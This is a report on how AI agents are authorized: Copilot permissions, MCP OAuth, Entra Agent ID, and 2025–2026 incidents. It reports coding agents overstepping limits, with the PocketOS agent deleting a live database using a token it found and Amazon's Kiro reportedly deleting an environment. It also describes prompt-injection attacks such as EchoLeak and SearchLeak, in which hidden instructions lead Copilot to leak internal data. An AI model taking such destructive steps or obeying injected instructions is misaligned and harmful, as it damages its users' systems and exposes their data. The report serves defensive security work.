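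Two inconsistent results are a reason for some caution about the tests. Claude Enterprise couldn't decrypt an encrypted file in one test, but showed a preview of an encrypted file's content in another. The difference between the two was a data loss prevention rule written for Copilot, which shouldn't have affected Claude. The outcome may have depended on something Microsoft didn't record, such as what the search service returned each time.

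A live query also sends data outside Microsoft 365, because the assistant's supplier receives whatever SharePoint returns. Even without the content, a file name such as "Restructuring Final" can reveal a lot.

### Authorization in the Model Context Protocol

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as a common way to connect agents to tools. Instead of writing each function, a developer who wants an agent to read invoices can connect it to an existing MCP server, a program that offers tools such as "find invoice". By July 2026, developers were downloading MCP's software development kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). This figure doesn't measure users, because one project can download the kits many times.

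The Model Context Protocol (MCP) at first had no authentication requirements for remote servers. According to Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, a March 2025 revision adopted OAuth 2.1, and a June 2025 revision required servers to check that each token was meant for them. The July 2026 version was still the newest on the MCP blog in November.

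Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) applies the OAuth roles to agents. The MCP client, which is the part of the agent that sends requests, is the OAuth client. The MCP server is the resource server, and a separate authorization server signs the user in and issues tokens. A connection starts like this:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The MCP server refuses it and tells the client where to find its authorization server, and ideally which scopes it needs.
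2. The client opens the user's browser at the authorization server and includes the address of the MCP server it wants to use.
3. After the usual sign-in and approval, the client exchanges its code for a token, again naming the MCP server.
4. The client sends the token with every request, and the MCP server checks that the token is for that server.

The address in steps 2 and 3 ties the token to one server. If somebody steals the token Ana's agent uses for a calendar server, a payroll server should refuse it. This works only if the authorization server supports the feature, but clients have to send the address even if it doesn't.

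An MCP server often needs to call another service, as when an invoice server calls the company's accounting system. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids the server from passing on the token it received from the client. It must use a separate token issued by the accounting system's authorization server. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives several reasons. If the server forwards tokens without checking them, a thief with a stolen token can extract data through the server. The accounting system's log may also show the wrong source for a request, and controls that depend on knowing the caller, such as rate limits, can fail.

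This rules out the passed token, one of the four options in the comparison, at least where an MCP server sits between the agent and the data. It doesn't determine whose permissions the new token carries. The invoice server could obtain one that represents Ana or use a single service account for everybody. A server can follow every rule about tokens and still show Ana records that the accounting system wouldn't let her see.

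The rules on scopes are also looser than least privilege would suggest. If a server doesn't specify the scopes for a request, the client asks for every scope the server lists. The list should contain only basic scopes, but the server's developer decides what goes on it. When the agent later needs another scope, the client requests a new token with the old scopes plus the new one. This procedure only adds scopes, so an agent that starts by reading invoices and later has to correct one will keep the right to edit them.

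Authorization is optional in MCP. Servers that run on the user's own machine generally take credentials from the environment instead, so they again rely on something like the shared key or a personal token in a settings file.

### An attack through remembered consent

The protocol's security guide describes a confused deputy attack on MCP servers that connect to another company's service. Suppose the invoice server identifies itself to an accounting service with the same client ID for every agent. Ana approves the connection once, and the accounting service stores a cookie in her browser that records her approval.

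An attacker then registers a new client with the invoice server, gives their own web address as the place to send codes, and emails Ana a link. When she clicks it, the accounting service finds the cookie and skips the approval screen. The invoice server sends an authorization code to the attacker's address, and the attacker exchanges it for a token that gives access as Ana, who may not notice that anything happened.

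The attack works only if an MCP server lets unknown clients register themselves (dynamic client registration) and doesn't ask users to approve each new client. The specification now requires servers in this position to ask for that approval. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists dynamic registration among the features that new software should not adopt. In the replacement, the client's ID is a web address where the authorization server can look up the client's details.

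The July 2026 version also required clients to check which authorization server sent a response, if the response identifies the server, and barred them from reusing their credentials at a different server. Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* describes the direction as "less trust by default". Software that follows an older version doesn't gain these protections until its developers update it.

### How deployed servers authenticate

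At least three studies have measured how MCP servers authenticate. Zhou and colleagues searched the public internet for live servers. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) also tested public servers. *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, by Skverer (2025) for the security company Astrix, analysed published source code.

| Study | What it examined | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Skverer | Code of more than 5,200 open-source servers | 53% relied on long-lived secrets such as API keys; 8.5% used OAuth |
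| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live servers | 41% had no authentication; 29% used a fixed token or key; 30% used OAuth |
| Padilla | 414 live servers, July 2026 | 92% lacked OAuth |

A server without OAuth may still require a key, so Padilla's figure doesn't mean that 92% were open to everyone. The two studies of live servers report very different shares for OAuth, and the gap probably comes more from how they found their servers than from any change over a few months. Neither could include servers inside company networks, where many of the most sensitive ones presumably are.

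Zhou and colleagues checked a random selection of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data, so the 41% figure overstates the number of serious exposures. But one was a company's internal customer database with no authentication. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

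The researchers also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. On 114 of them, an anonymous person could register a client with any web address as the destination for authorization codes, which is one part of the attack on Ana. Eighty-one servers didn't properly enforce PKCE, a check that stops someone who intercepts a code from exchanging it for a token.

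These servers weren't a representative sample of those that use OAuth. The researchers chose only servers with dynamic registration, the feature behind the most common flaw, and had to leave out 316 that are likely to be among the better protected, because strict company access controls blocked the tests. The results therefore don't show that nearly every OAuth server has these flaws, though they do show that adopting OAuth doesn't make a server secure.

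There is less evidence on how often servers break the rule against passing tokens on. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) includes servers that forward tokens without properly verifying them, and others that run a tool without checking whether the caller may use it. It draws on problems that developers reported in public code projects, so it shows that these faults happen but not how common they are. A company can partly test its own servers by sending them a valid token meant for a different service. A server that follows the specification will refuse it.

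## From 2025: attacks and accidents that used an agent's access

An agent's effective access limits the harm it can do, whoever causes it. David C recommends judging a possible prompt injection by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. Researchers have demonstrated serious attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot and ServiceNow, though there is no evidence that criminals used them. Criminals did use tokens stolen from Drift, a chat agent, to take data from many companies. Coding agents have also reportedly played a part in the deletion of live systems, with no attacker involved.

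### EchoLeak and SearchLeak

In January 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security found a flaw, which they named EchoLeak, that let them extract confidential data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an employee one email. The paper *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attacker who has no account at the employee's company and cannot talk to Copilot. The attacker hides instructions in the email's text. If the employee later asks Copilot a question and its search picks up the email, those instructions can make Copilot add internal data to its answer. The data then goes to an outside server as the answer appears on screen, without the employee clicking anything.

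Copilot acted under the employee's identity and could read whatever she could. If the email had gone to Ana, the finance analyst from the earlier examples, Copilot could have read up to 40,000 files. Each answer draws on only a few passages, so a single email would have leaked far less, but the hidden instructions could ask for the most sensitive details in Copilot's context.

Aim reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. Both companies published the details on 11 June. Microsoft had no evidence that anyone had used EchoLeak in an attack. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* gives the flaw's severity score as 9.3 out of 10.

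Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known prompt injection weaponised to take data from an AI system in production. The only known attackers were the researchers. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a similar, earlier flaw in Copilot, found in February 2024 and fixed that July. A malicious email could make Copilot search the user's inbox and put the results into a link. Unlike EchoLeak, this attack sent no data out unless the user clicked the link.

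Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack of the same name that also required a click. When an employee follows a link to a genuine Microsoft address, Copilot's enterprise search carries out instructions contained in the link. Varonis' published example sent the attacker the subject line of one email, which can be enough to do damage because some services put sign-in codes there. Varonis says an attacker could also get salary data, acquisition plans and meeting notes because Copilot has the user's full permissions, but its write-up doesn't show such files being stolen.

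Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the official record of 4 June, rates SearchLeak critical but scores it only 6.5, partly because the attack requires the victim to take part. The score is the same for every customer, so it doesn't reflect how much a particular victim can read, which a company has to work out from its own permissions.

The record lists the flaw as fully mitigated and not exploited. Microsoft runs the service and presumably has good logs, so the listing deserves some weight, but it isn't conclusive. A successful attack would have looked much like an employee using Copilot to search her own mail.

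Varonis found a related flaw, CoSnitch, which Microsoft patched in August 2026. According to United Nations University, it affected only the consumer version of Copilot. An attacker could plant instructions in Copilot's memory that remained after the victim changed her password, so changing credentials does not always end an attack on an assistant.

### Why every permission check passed

In both Microsoft 365 cases, the rule E = U ∩ S worked as designed. Ana may read her own mail and files, and Copilot read them with her permissions. The failure was a confused deputy problem, because Copilot used Ana's authority on behalf of somebody who had none.

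Limiting Hardy's compiler to its user's rights would have protected the billing file. Copilot already has that limit, but the limit doesn't help when the attacker wants something Ana is allowed to read, as in the earlier invoice example.

One remedy is to keep outsiders' text away from internal data. Aim's researchers argued that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data. Reddy and Gujral suggest marking external content and never mixing it directly with internal documents. They report that Microsoft's patches added options to keep external communications out of Copilot in some contexts. Separating the two is a drawback for Ana, who may want Copilot to compare a supplier's email with the supplier's contract.

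Marking external documents would probably not have stopped SearchLeak, because the instructions arrived in the place meant for the user's own question. It would be better for Copilot to show Ana any question that came from a link and wait for her to submit it. She might still submit it without reading it, but the attack would need more than a click on an innocent-looking link.

Filters for malicious text are less dependable. Microsoft already had one, and Aim's email got past it. David C is wary of blocking known phrases because attackers can reword an attack in endless ways, and prefers fixed limits on what the system can do.

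The most useful fixed limit in these cases would have been one on where data could go. If an answer can't contact an outside server, the attacker gets nothing, even when Copilot follows the instructions and reads a salary file. Microsoft restricted the sites an answer could load content from, but in both attacks the researchers found an approved Microsoft service that would pass the data on. A list of approved destinations therefore has to exclude services that forward requests to an address the sender chooses.

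Attacks like EchoLeak matter more now that assistants can act. In 2025 Copilot couldn't send email by itself, so EchoLeak depended on a flaw in how it displayed answers. Copilot Cowork has a built-in ability to send email, so an attacker would mainly have to get past the approval preview.

### An impostor and a powerful agent in ServiceNow

A flaw in ServiceNow, the IT support platform, let an outsider who knew an employee's email address impersonate that employee without a password or second sign-in check. AppOmni's *Agentic AI security vulnerability*, by the person who found the flaw, traces it to the connections that ServiceNow added for outside AI agents. ServiceNow had shipped the same secret to every customer for these connections, which accepted an email address alone as proof of the user's identity.

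AppOmni considered this flaw fairly low-risk on its own, because an impostor could send messages to support staff in a colleague's name but couldn't see the replies. The danger came from an example agent that ServiceNow supplied with its AI software. It could create records in any table, including those that hold user accounts and roles. In AppOmni's test, an outsider posing as an administrator used the agent to create a new administrator account.

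The agent's access still depended on whom the outsider impersonated. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the entry in the public register of software flaws, an attacker could perform the operations that the impersonated person "is entitled to perform". Posing as an ordinary employee would have given an outsider much less access than posing as an administrator. E was again U ∩ S, but U belonged to the wrong person. The system checked the administrator's permissions correctly but failed to establish who was asking.

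Asking for approval didn't help either. The agent asked for confirmation before it created a record, but the question went to the conversation that the impostor controlled, so the impostor could answer it. Approval prompts like Cowork's are useful against injected text because the real user sees them.

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. A week later, ServiceNow had replaced the shared credentials, removed the agent and updated most of the systems it hosts. Customers who run the software themselves had to install the update. The flaw has a severity score of 9.3 in the register, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded no exploitation as of January 2026.

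The register classifies the flaw as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", which describes the example agent well but leaves out the faulty identity check. AppOmni notes that customers can build agents just as powerful as the one ServiceNow removed. It also found that an active agent could run through this route even if it wasn't deployed to any chat channel, so an administrator who looked only at deployed agents would have missed it.

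### The theft of Drift's tokens

Salesloft's Drift is an AI chat agent for sales and marketing. Customers connected it to Salesforce, where they kept records of their own clients, and Drift held OAuth tokens for those connections. According to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, Salesloft confirmed that intruders had access to its development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens.

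The thefts from Salesforce took place between 8 and 18 August, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The thieves exported support cases and records of accounts, users and sales opportunities, then searched them for passwords and keys to other services. They also used Drift's tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

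The thieves used the chat agent's tokens directly and didn't have to trick the agent, so a better model, a prompt filter or an approval screen would have made no difference. There was also no flaw in Salesforce's core platform, which received valid tokens and answered the requests. The grant limited the email thefts to accounts that someone had specifically connected to Drift, so the thieves could not reach others at the same company.

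On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens for Salesforce. Eight days later, Google advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as potentially compromised.

Some victims no longer used the product. Zscaler had stopped using Drift in July for unrelated reasons, according to CyberScoop. Trend Micro reports that SpyCloud, a former Salesloft customer, was also breached, which suggests that its token still worked after the contract ended. Neither company still needed any of the access it had granted.

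The stolen records could also give attackers access to other systems. Cloudflare searched its stolen support cases and found 104 of its own API tokens, which customers had evidently included in their messages. It saw no suspicious use of them and replaced them all. A review of Drift's scopes would have shown that it could read support cases, but not that the cases contained credentials.

The thieves also targeted Okta but failed to get in. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* attributes this to a rule that limited which internet addresses could connect to the company's Salesforce account, so the stolen token didn't work from the thieves' machines. Okta's Bradbury told CyberScoop that setting up such restrictions can take days or weeks of testing, which may explain why so many other customers didn't have them.

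### Deletions without an attacker

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. The AI Incident Database identifies the agent as Cursor, reportedly running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it hit a credentials problem. heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, which follows the founder's account, says that the agent chose to delete a storage volume to solve the problem and found a token for doing so in an unrelated place.

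Nobody had given the agent this token for its task. According to Mondoo, someone had created it to add and remove web domains, and the founder hadn't known how much else it allowed. The token gave access to the company's whole account at Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the database. Because the token was valid, Railway carried out the request, as it would have for any deployment script.

Railway recovered the data, so the lasting loss was small, but the incident disrupted PocketOS and its customers. Abdelwahab gives Railway's account of the fix in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Users who deleted a volume on Railway's website already had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. Railway has now added the same delay to the API and a similar one for backups, which had seemed to disappear along with the database.

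Abdelwahab says that the right scope existed but that Railway hadn't made it obvious which one to choose. This is only partly convincing. Railway's ordinary tokens can cover an account, a workspace, or a project down to a single environment. As he describes them, these options limit where a token works but not what it can do there. A token limited to staging would have protected the live database, but a token for managing the live site's domains could presumably still have deleted its data. PocketOS needed a token that could only change domains.

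The cause of an earlier incident at Amazon is disputed. In December 2025, a tool that helps customers track their cloud spending went down in one of Amazon's 39 regions. Reuters, summarising a Financial Times report, says that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes, that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon blames a misconfigured role and denies that AI was the cause. It also says that it received no customer inquiries about the interruption and that the newspaper's claim of a second event affecting its cloud is entirely false.

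The two explanations of the December event are compatible. An agent may have chosen a destructive step, and the engineer's role may have wrongly allowed it. Amazon told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorization by default and that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon is right that a person or an ordinary script could have made the same change with that role. The agent still matters, because it may try to finish a task with an excessive permission that a person would rarely use and may never notice. Amazon now requires a second person's review for access to live systems.

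### What narrower access would have changed

These judgments are about what would have happened otherwise, so some are less certain than others.

| Case | Access involved | Effect of narrower access | Other defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak and SearchLeak | Whatever Copilot could read for the victim | Smaller possible loss | Limits on where answers can send data |
| ServiceNow | An administrator's rights, through an agent that could write to any table | Would have blocked the takeover AppOmni showed, but not the impersonation | A proper identity check |
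| Drift, current customers | The records and mail open to Drift's tokens | Smaller loss | Accepting tokens only from known addresses |
| Drift, former customers | The same kind of access, with no remaining use | No loss if the customer had revoked the token | Accepting tokens only from known addresses |
| PocketOS | Everything in its Railway account | No deletion if the token could only manage domains | A delay before deletion |
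| Amazon | The engineer's role | Probably no deletion | Review by a second person |

Narrower access works best where the harmful action has nothing to do with the job. A token for managing web domains doesn't need permission to delete databases. The example agent in ServiceNow likewise had a tool with far broader write access than any one purpose required, much as Tenable's booking tool could change a price.

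Limiting access works less well in the Copilot cases because the attacker wants the same files the user needs. Cutting Ana's access from 40,000 files to the 400 her job uses would remove 99% of the files an attacker could reach through her. But the remaining 400 include the invoices and bank details that someone attacking a finance analyst is probably looking for.

Cleaning up permissions has another benefit, which a count of Ana's files doesn't show. Suppose that N employees can open a salary spreadsheet and that an attack on any one of them has a chance q of exposing it. If the attacks succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

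P = 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ.

If q is 1 in 1,000 (an invented figure), P is about 99% when 5,000 employees can open the file and about 1% when 10 can. The real improvement would be smaller if the attacker knew who the 10 were and focused on them. Companies still have a good reason to fix oversharing, even if they trust all their employees.

For Drift, the benefit of limiting access depends on which records the chat agent needed. A sales agent has an obvious use for contacts and sales opportunities and a less obvious one for support cases. If Drift had not had access to support cases, the thieves would have got fewer of the passwords and keys they were looking for, but they could still have taken the client records Drift needed.

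The formulas for effective access also need a correction. PocketOS's agent used a token it came across, and Drift's thieves searched stolen records for more keys. If Cᵢ is what the i-th credential within reach opens, the access at risk is closer to

E ∪ C₁ ∪ C₂ ∪ … ∪ Cₖ.

An agent that can read only one folder may have access to a whole cloud account if someone has left a token for the whole account in that folder. Removing such tokens can reduce risk more than removing thousands of ordinary files.

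Each of the other defences covers only some of these cases. Okta blocked a stolen token by restricting the internet addresses it could be used from, but that wouldn't have stopped EchoLeak, because Copilot was running from its usual location. Limits on outgoing data don't prevent a deletion. A 48-hour delay gives people time to undo a deletion, but they can't retrieve a file once it has reached an attacker.

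Delays and reviews are also easier to apply when a service can tell that a request comes from an agent. Railway's interface could not treat PocketOS's agent more strictly than a deployment script, because the token identified the account and not the software using it. Railway responded by delaying deletions for everyone.

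## From 2025: separate identities for agents in the company directory

Railway couldn't tell PocketOS's agent from an ordinary script, and a company can have the same problem with its own agents. If Ana's agent works through her ordinary session, or with a key that several programs share, the company can't write a rule for that agent alone or identify its actions in a log. Suppliers now give agents their own entries in the directory that already lists employees and applications.

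The main example is Microsoft's Entra Agent ID. Microsoft announced controls for managing and protecting agents at Ignite in November 2025, and its *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users* (2026) dates general availability to 1 May 2026. In Copilot Studio, the identities began as an optional preview. KBY Technologies' *Copilot Studio Entra Agent ID* (2026) reports that every new agent there now gets one and that administrators can't opt out, though Microsoft's pages give both May and July as the start date for this change. Microsoft began automatically migrating older agents in September, according to Entra Diff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a log of changes to Microsoft's documentation.

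Directories could already hold programs. A developer would register an application, give it a secret and permissions, and have the agent sign in with that secret. This works well for one backup job, but with fifty similar agents, somebody has to manage fifty secrets and fifty sets of permissions, or let the agents share one account and no longer be able to tell them apart.

### Four kinds of directory entry

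Microsoft gives the example of a company that uses a "Sales Assistant Agent" in several teams, such as North America, South America and enterprise sales. The agents have the same design, but each one runs separately. Entra represents them with up to four kinds of entry:

| Entry | What it represents | Credentials | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identity blueprint | A kind of agent, such as the sales assistant | Holds them for every agent of that kind | Lists which permissions its agents may inherit |
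| Blueprint principal | The blueprint's presence in one tenant | None | Holds the grants that agents inherit |
| Agent identity | One agent, such as the North America assistant | None | Has its own grants and any inherited ones |
| Agent user account (optional) | The same agent as a member of staff | No password; relies on the agent identity | Has group memberships and licences, like an employee's account |

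The blueprint therefore holds the credentials, and the agent identity is the account that gets access to data. Microsoft writes at one point that each agent has its own credentials, but on its page about agent identities it writes that these identities have none. The security company Compass Security found that it couldn't add credentials to an agent identity or to a blueprint principal.

An agent identity works in only one tenant and belongs to only one blueprint. It can also have a sponsor, the person responsible for the agent. The next section covers the sponsor's duties.

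Grouping agents under a blueprint lets administrators apply one policy to every sales assistant, withdraw a permission from all of them, or disable the blueprint so that none can authenticate. But disabling a blueprint can also cause an outage. KBY Technologies describes one for Copilot Studio's agents that an administrator might mistake for clutter. Disabling it makes copying, restoring and provisioning agents fail. Under Microsoft's general rule, agents already running under it should also stop authenticating.

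### How an agent acts for a signed-in user

Suppose Ana's company registers its invoice agent under a blueprint for finance agents, and Ana uses the agent through a web page. Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* describes an on-behalf-of flow that would run like this:

1. Ana signs in to the web page, which gets a token for her, called Tc. The token's audience, meaning the service it is for, is the blueprint.
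2. The web page sends Tc to the agent's program.
3. The program authenticates with the blueprint's credential and names the agent identity it wants to use. Entra returns an exchange token, T1.
4. The program makes a new request as the agent identity. It includes T1 to show which agent it is, Tc to show that it is working for Ana, and the scope it wants at the file store.
5. Entra checks both tokens and returns one that works at the file store.

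Before any of this, Ana has to approve the web page's access to the agent. Red Canary explains that the approval uses a scope called access_agent, which the blueprint has to offer.

Entra checks the audience of Tc and rejects the token if it was issued for another service, such as Microsoft Graph. Without this check, an agent that got hold of any of Ana's tokens could try to exchange it for access to her files. Entra also confirms that the blueprint obtained T1 and that T1 names the agent identity making the request, so a sales agent can't use its own blueprint's token to present itself as a finance agent.

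Microsoft corrected its description of these checks on 11 August 2026, according to Entra Diff's *Agent On Behalf Of Oauth Flow* (2026). T1 is addressed to Entra's token exchange service, but Microsoft's *Agent autonomous app OAuth flow* says it is addressed to the blueprint. Few developers should need to know this, because Microsoft recommends its ready-made libraries and warns that writing the requests by hand is error-prone.

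The final token has Ana as its subject and the agent identity as its actor. This is delegation, not impersonation, so the file store can detect that an agent is acting for Ana. The agent's effective access is still U ∩ S. If S includes permission to read all files, the agent can open the same 40,000 files as before.

The flow makes stolen credentials less useful. A thief who copies Tc can't exchange it without authenticating as the blueprint, and one who steals the blueprint's credential can't open Ana's files without a token from Ana. But someone who controls the running agent has both the token and the credential. The agent can also receive a refresh token for background work, so its access to Ana's files may continue after she closes the page.

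### Why an agent can't ask its user for consent

Unlike an ordinary application on Microsoft's platform, an agent identity can't prompt Ana for consent. Neither the agent identity nor its blueprint can start an interactive sign-in, and an attempt to get her consent for the agent identity returns an error. An administrator has to approve the agent's delegated permissions beforehand.

Entra Diff dates the explicit statement of this rule to August as well. Microsoft's older guide, *Authenticate users and acquire tokens for interactive agents*, told developers they could send users a consent link for a particular agent identity. The newer page is more likely to be right because it gives the exact error that such a link produces. Microsoft says it wants all agent authentication to happen programmatically, with a separate application handling the user's sign-in.

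Administrators can approve permissions for many agents at once through inheritance. Compass Security found that an agent inherits a permission only if the blueprint allows its agents to inherit it and an administrator has granted it to the blueprint principal. Let D be the permissions granted directly to one agent identity, B those the blueprint allows its agents to inherit, and K those granted to the blueprint principal. Then the agent's scopes are

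S = D ∪ (B ∩ K).

B can be a short list or cover everything a service offers. Suppose the company has ten finance agents, B covers all of Microsoft Graph, and K contains only permission to read files. One agent needs to email payment reminders, so an administrator adds the mail-sending permission to K. All ten agents can now send mail, including the invoice agent, which never needed to. That agent has both permissions that the hidden line in the supplier's invoice was meant to exploit. The administrator should have added the permission to D for the reminder agent only.

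This mistake is easy to miss. Compass Security notes that inherited permissions don't appear on the agent identity's own entry, so a reviewer also has to check the blueprint and its principal. An administrator's approval may well be more careful than Ana's, since she wants to get on with her work, but it covers all the agents under the blueprint, including future ones.

### Agents that act alone or have their own mailbox

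An agent that runs overnight has no token from Ana. The program gets T1 the same way, then exchanges it for a token whose subject is the agent identity. The permissions for this are application permissions, which only an administrator can grant, and no employee's rights limit them.

An agent user account lets an agent use services that accept only user accounts, and lets colleagues write to the agent as they would to a person. According to Microsoft's *Agent 365 Identity*, the account appears in the organisation chart and can have a mailbox and file storage if the company buys it a licence. It has no password and can't use multifactor sign-in. It is permanently linked to its agent identity, and deleting that identity deletes the account. To get a token, the program must make three exchanges, acting first as the blueprint, then as the agent identity, and then as the user account.

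| | For Ana | Alone | With its own user account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the token | Ana | The agent identity | The agent's user account |
| Needs a token from Ana? | Yes | No | No |
| What limits access | Ana's rights and the agent's scopes | Permissions granted to the agent | The account's own rights and the agent's scopes |
| Whom a Conditional Access policy must cover | Ana | The agent identity or its blueprint | The agent's user account |

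Giving an agent its own user account can be a good way to limit its access, because the company can share only the folders the agent needs. The company could undo this by adding the account to large groups. If SharePoint treats the account as an employee's, the agent may gain access to everything shared with "Everyone except external users", such as a salary spreadsheet in a forgotten budget folder.

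KBY Technologies reports that Copilot Studio began previewing agents with their own accounts and mailboxes in October 2026. Every new agent now also gets Microsoft's tools for working with company data by default, with write operations turned on, subject to the company's policies.

### What Compass Security could grant to an agent

Microsoft doesn't let administrators give agents certain powerful roles and permissions. An agent can't be a Global Administrator, the role that controls the whole tenant, and it can't get permission to read every chat. In June 2026, Compass Security published tests of these limits. The researcher tried to assign agent identities 1,041 permissions from 79 services. Entra blocked 97 and allowed 944.

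Compass Security classed six of the accepted permissions as dangerous because they could help someone gain control of the tenant. One lets an agent change the entries of other applications, including their credentials. Microsoft blocks a permission with a slightly different name that can do much the same thing. The 91% acceptance rate is less serious by itself, since most permissions are narrow and an agent with none would be useless. An administrator would also still have to grant the permissions before an agent could use them.

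This weakness is common in block lists, because whoever maintains one has to anticipate every permission with a similar effect while suppliers keep adding new permissions. A list of approved permissions would fail more safely, but companies would complain whenever an agent needed something that wasn't on it. Compass Security also found no restrictions on the roles agents could hold in Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, where an agent could even be an Owner.

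Microsoft has since loosened one of its limits: its documentation now allows custom directory roles for agents. Entra Diff lists no block on any of the six permissions among the changes up to November 2026. That isn't conclusive, because Microsoft keeps its list of blocked permissions among its Graph pages. A company can check by trying to assign one of the six to a test agent in a test tenant.

Compass Security did its research in about two weeks and didn't examine Conditional Access. Its tests show what Entra accepted at the time, not how many companies have agents with dangerous permissions.

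### One credential for many agents

Compass Security also ran about 460 tests of who could change the new entries, using different roles, permissions, owners and sponsors. Only 60 succeeded, and a success wasn't necessarily a flaw, because some roles are supposed to have this control. Agent ID Administrators, AI Administrators and a blueprint's owner could make every change that the researcher tried on the blueprint. Two older roles for managing applications couldn't control the agent entries at all, and a sponsor could only add more sponsors. According to Microsoft's current documentation, sponsors can also disable an agent.

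The owner's power is the main concern, because an owner can add a credential to the blueprint and then act as any of its agents. If Aᵢ is what the i-th agent may do without a user, someone with the blueprint's credential can reach

A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ … ∪ Aₙ.

In the sales example, suppose each agent can read only its own team's customer records. An attacker who tricks the North America agent gets only the North American records, but one who steals the blueprint's credential gets every team's records. Separate agent identities therefore limit the damage from one misbehaving agent, but not from the theft of the credential they share. That theft also exposes the agents' user accounts.

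Ten ordinary applications with separate secrets would limit the damage from a single theft better than a blueprint, but a developer might store all ten secrets in the same place, where a thief could take them together. A blueprint leaves only one credential to protect. Microsoft recommends using a managed identity for the blueprint instead of a stored secret. This helps against leaked settings files, but not against an attacker who controls an owner's account.

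Companies can reduce the risk by giving a blueprint few owners and protecting those owners as carefully as they protect administrators. Each sensitive agent should also have its own blueprint. If the payroll agent shares one with an agent that answers questions about the canteen, the canteen agent's owner can act as the payroll agent. Companies should also check who can create blueprints, because one setting lets any user in the tenant do so.

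A blueprint can also come from a supplier, which then keeps the credential. Once a customer's administrator approves the blueprint, the supplier can create new agents in the customer's tenant, and these inherit whatever the administrator approved. Compass Security found that blueprints always had permission to create agents, even when the administrator's portal didn't show it. The customer therefore depends on how well the supplier protects the credential, much as Drift's customers depended on Salesloft. Microsoft's rule that an agent identity works in only one tenant doesn't prevent this, because the new agents belong to the customer's tenant.

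### Which sign-in rules apply to an agent

Entra applies a company's Conditional Access policies whenever it issues or refreshes a token. Microsoft explains that the result depends on the token's subject. This has an unexpected effect on agents that work for users.

When the invoice agent works on Ana's behalf, she is the subject, so policies for Ana apply instead of policies for the agent. According to Entra Diff's summary of later documentation changes, Microsoft made explicit that selecting an agent identity in a policy doesn't cover on-behalf-of traffic.

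Suppose an administrator writes a policy that blocks the invoice agent from SharePoint. The agent's overnight run fails, so the policy appears to work. But when Ana asks the agent about an invoice the next morning, it still opens SharePoint because the token's subject is Ana. Blocking Ana instead would presumably also stop her from opening SharePoint herself.

To stop the agent without affecting Ana, the administrator can disable the agent's identity. The program then can't complete the exchange for any user. Removing the agent's delegated permissions should also work if the administrator removes inherited ones too. Tokens the agent already has may keep working until they expire. In Compass Security's two examples of agents acting alone, the tokens lasted about ten and twenty minutes.

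For on-behalf-of events, Microsoft directs administrators to the logs of users' non-interactive sign-ins. An investigator who searches only for agent sign-ins could miss most of what the invoice agent does during the day.

A policy for "all users" doesn't cover agent user accounts, even though the directory treats them as users in other ways. A policy for the agent identity or the blueprint doesn't cover the linked user account either, so the company needs a separate policy. As of about May 2026, the only target Microsoft offered for such policies was all agents acting as users.

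For agents that act alone, Microsoft suggests a policy that blocks every agent except approved ones. This is a good default because a new agent gets no access until someone approves it. Microsoft advises administrators to run the policy in report-only mode first to see which agents it would block. They can approve a whole blueprint, or label agents and resources and base the policy on the labels.

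All of this has gaps that a company might not expect:

- Conditional Access covers only services that use Entra for sign-in. An agent that uses an API key bypasses it completely.
- It doesn't work in a tenant that uses security defaults, Microsoft's preset protections.
- It doesn't apply when a blueprint creates a new agent.
- Policies for agents require extra licences, either Microsoft 365 E7 or Agent 365 combined with another plan. A company without them gets the identities but can't write policies for them.

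The user's own sign-in rules therefore matter most for an assistant that works on the user's behalf. Microsoft (2026) reports that 57% of organisations still rely on sign-in methods vulnerable to phishing. If an attacker signs in as Ana, the agent will work for the attacker, and every check in the exchange will pass.

### Temporary permissions

At Ignite in November 2026, Microsoft also announced a preview that extends Privileged Identity Management to agents. This service gives a person a powerful role only while they need it. An agent that corrects invoices for half an hour a day would hold permission to edit them about 2% of the time, so a thief who stole its credential at a random moment would probably get only read access.

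The benefit of temporary permissions depends on who can turn them on. If the agent can do so whenever it decides a task requires it, an instruction hidden in an invoice may lead it to turn them on. A fixed schedule or approval by a person would be safer. Permissions that last half an hour also don't prevent an attack during that half hour.

In its December summary, Microsoft (2026) describes a related preview for application roles, which are permissions that an individual application defines. This could help with a company's own invoice system, where it may be important to distinguish entering a payment from approving one.

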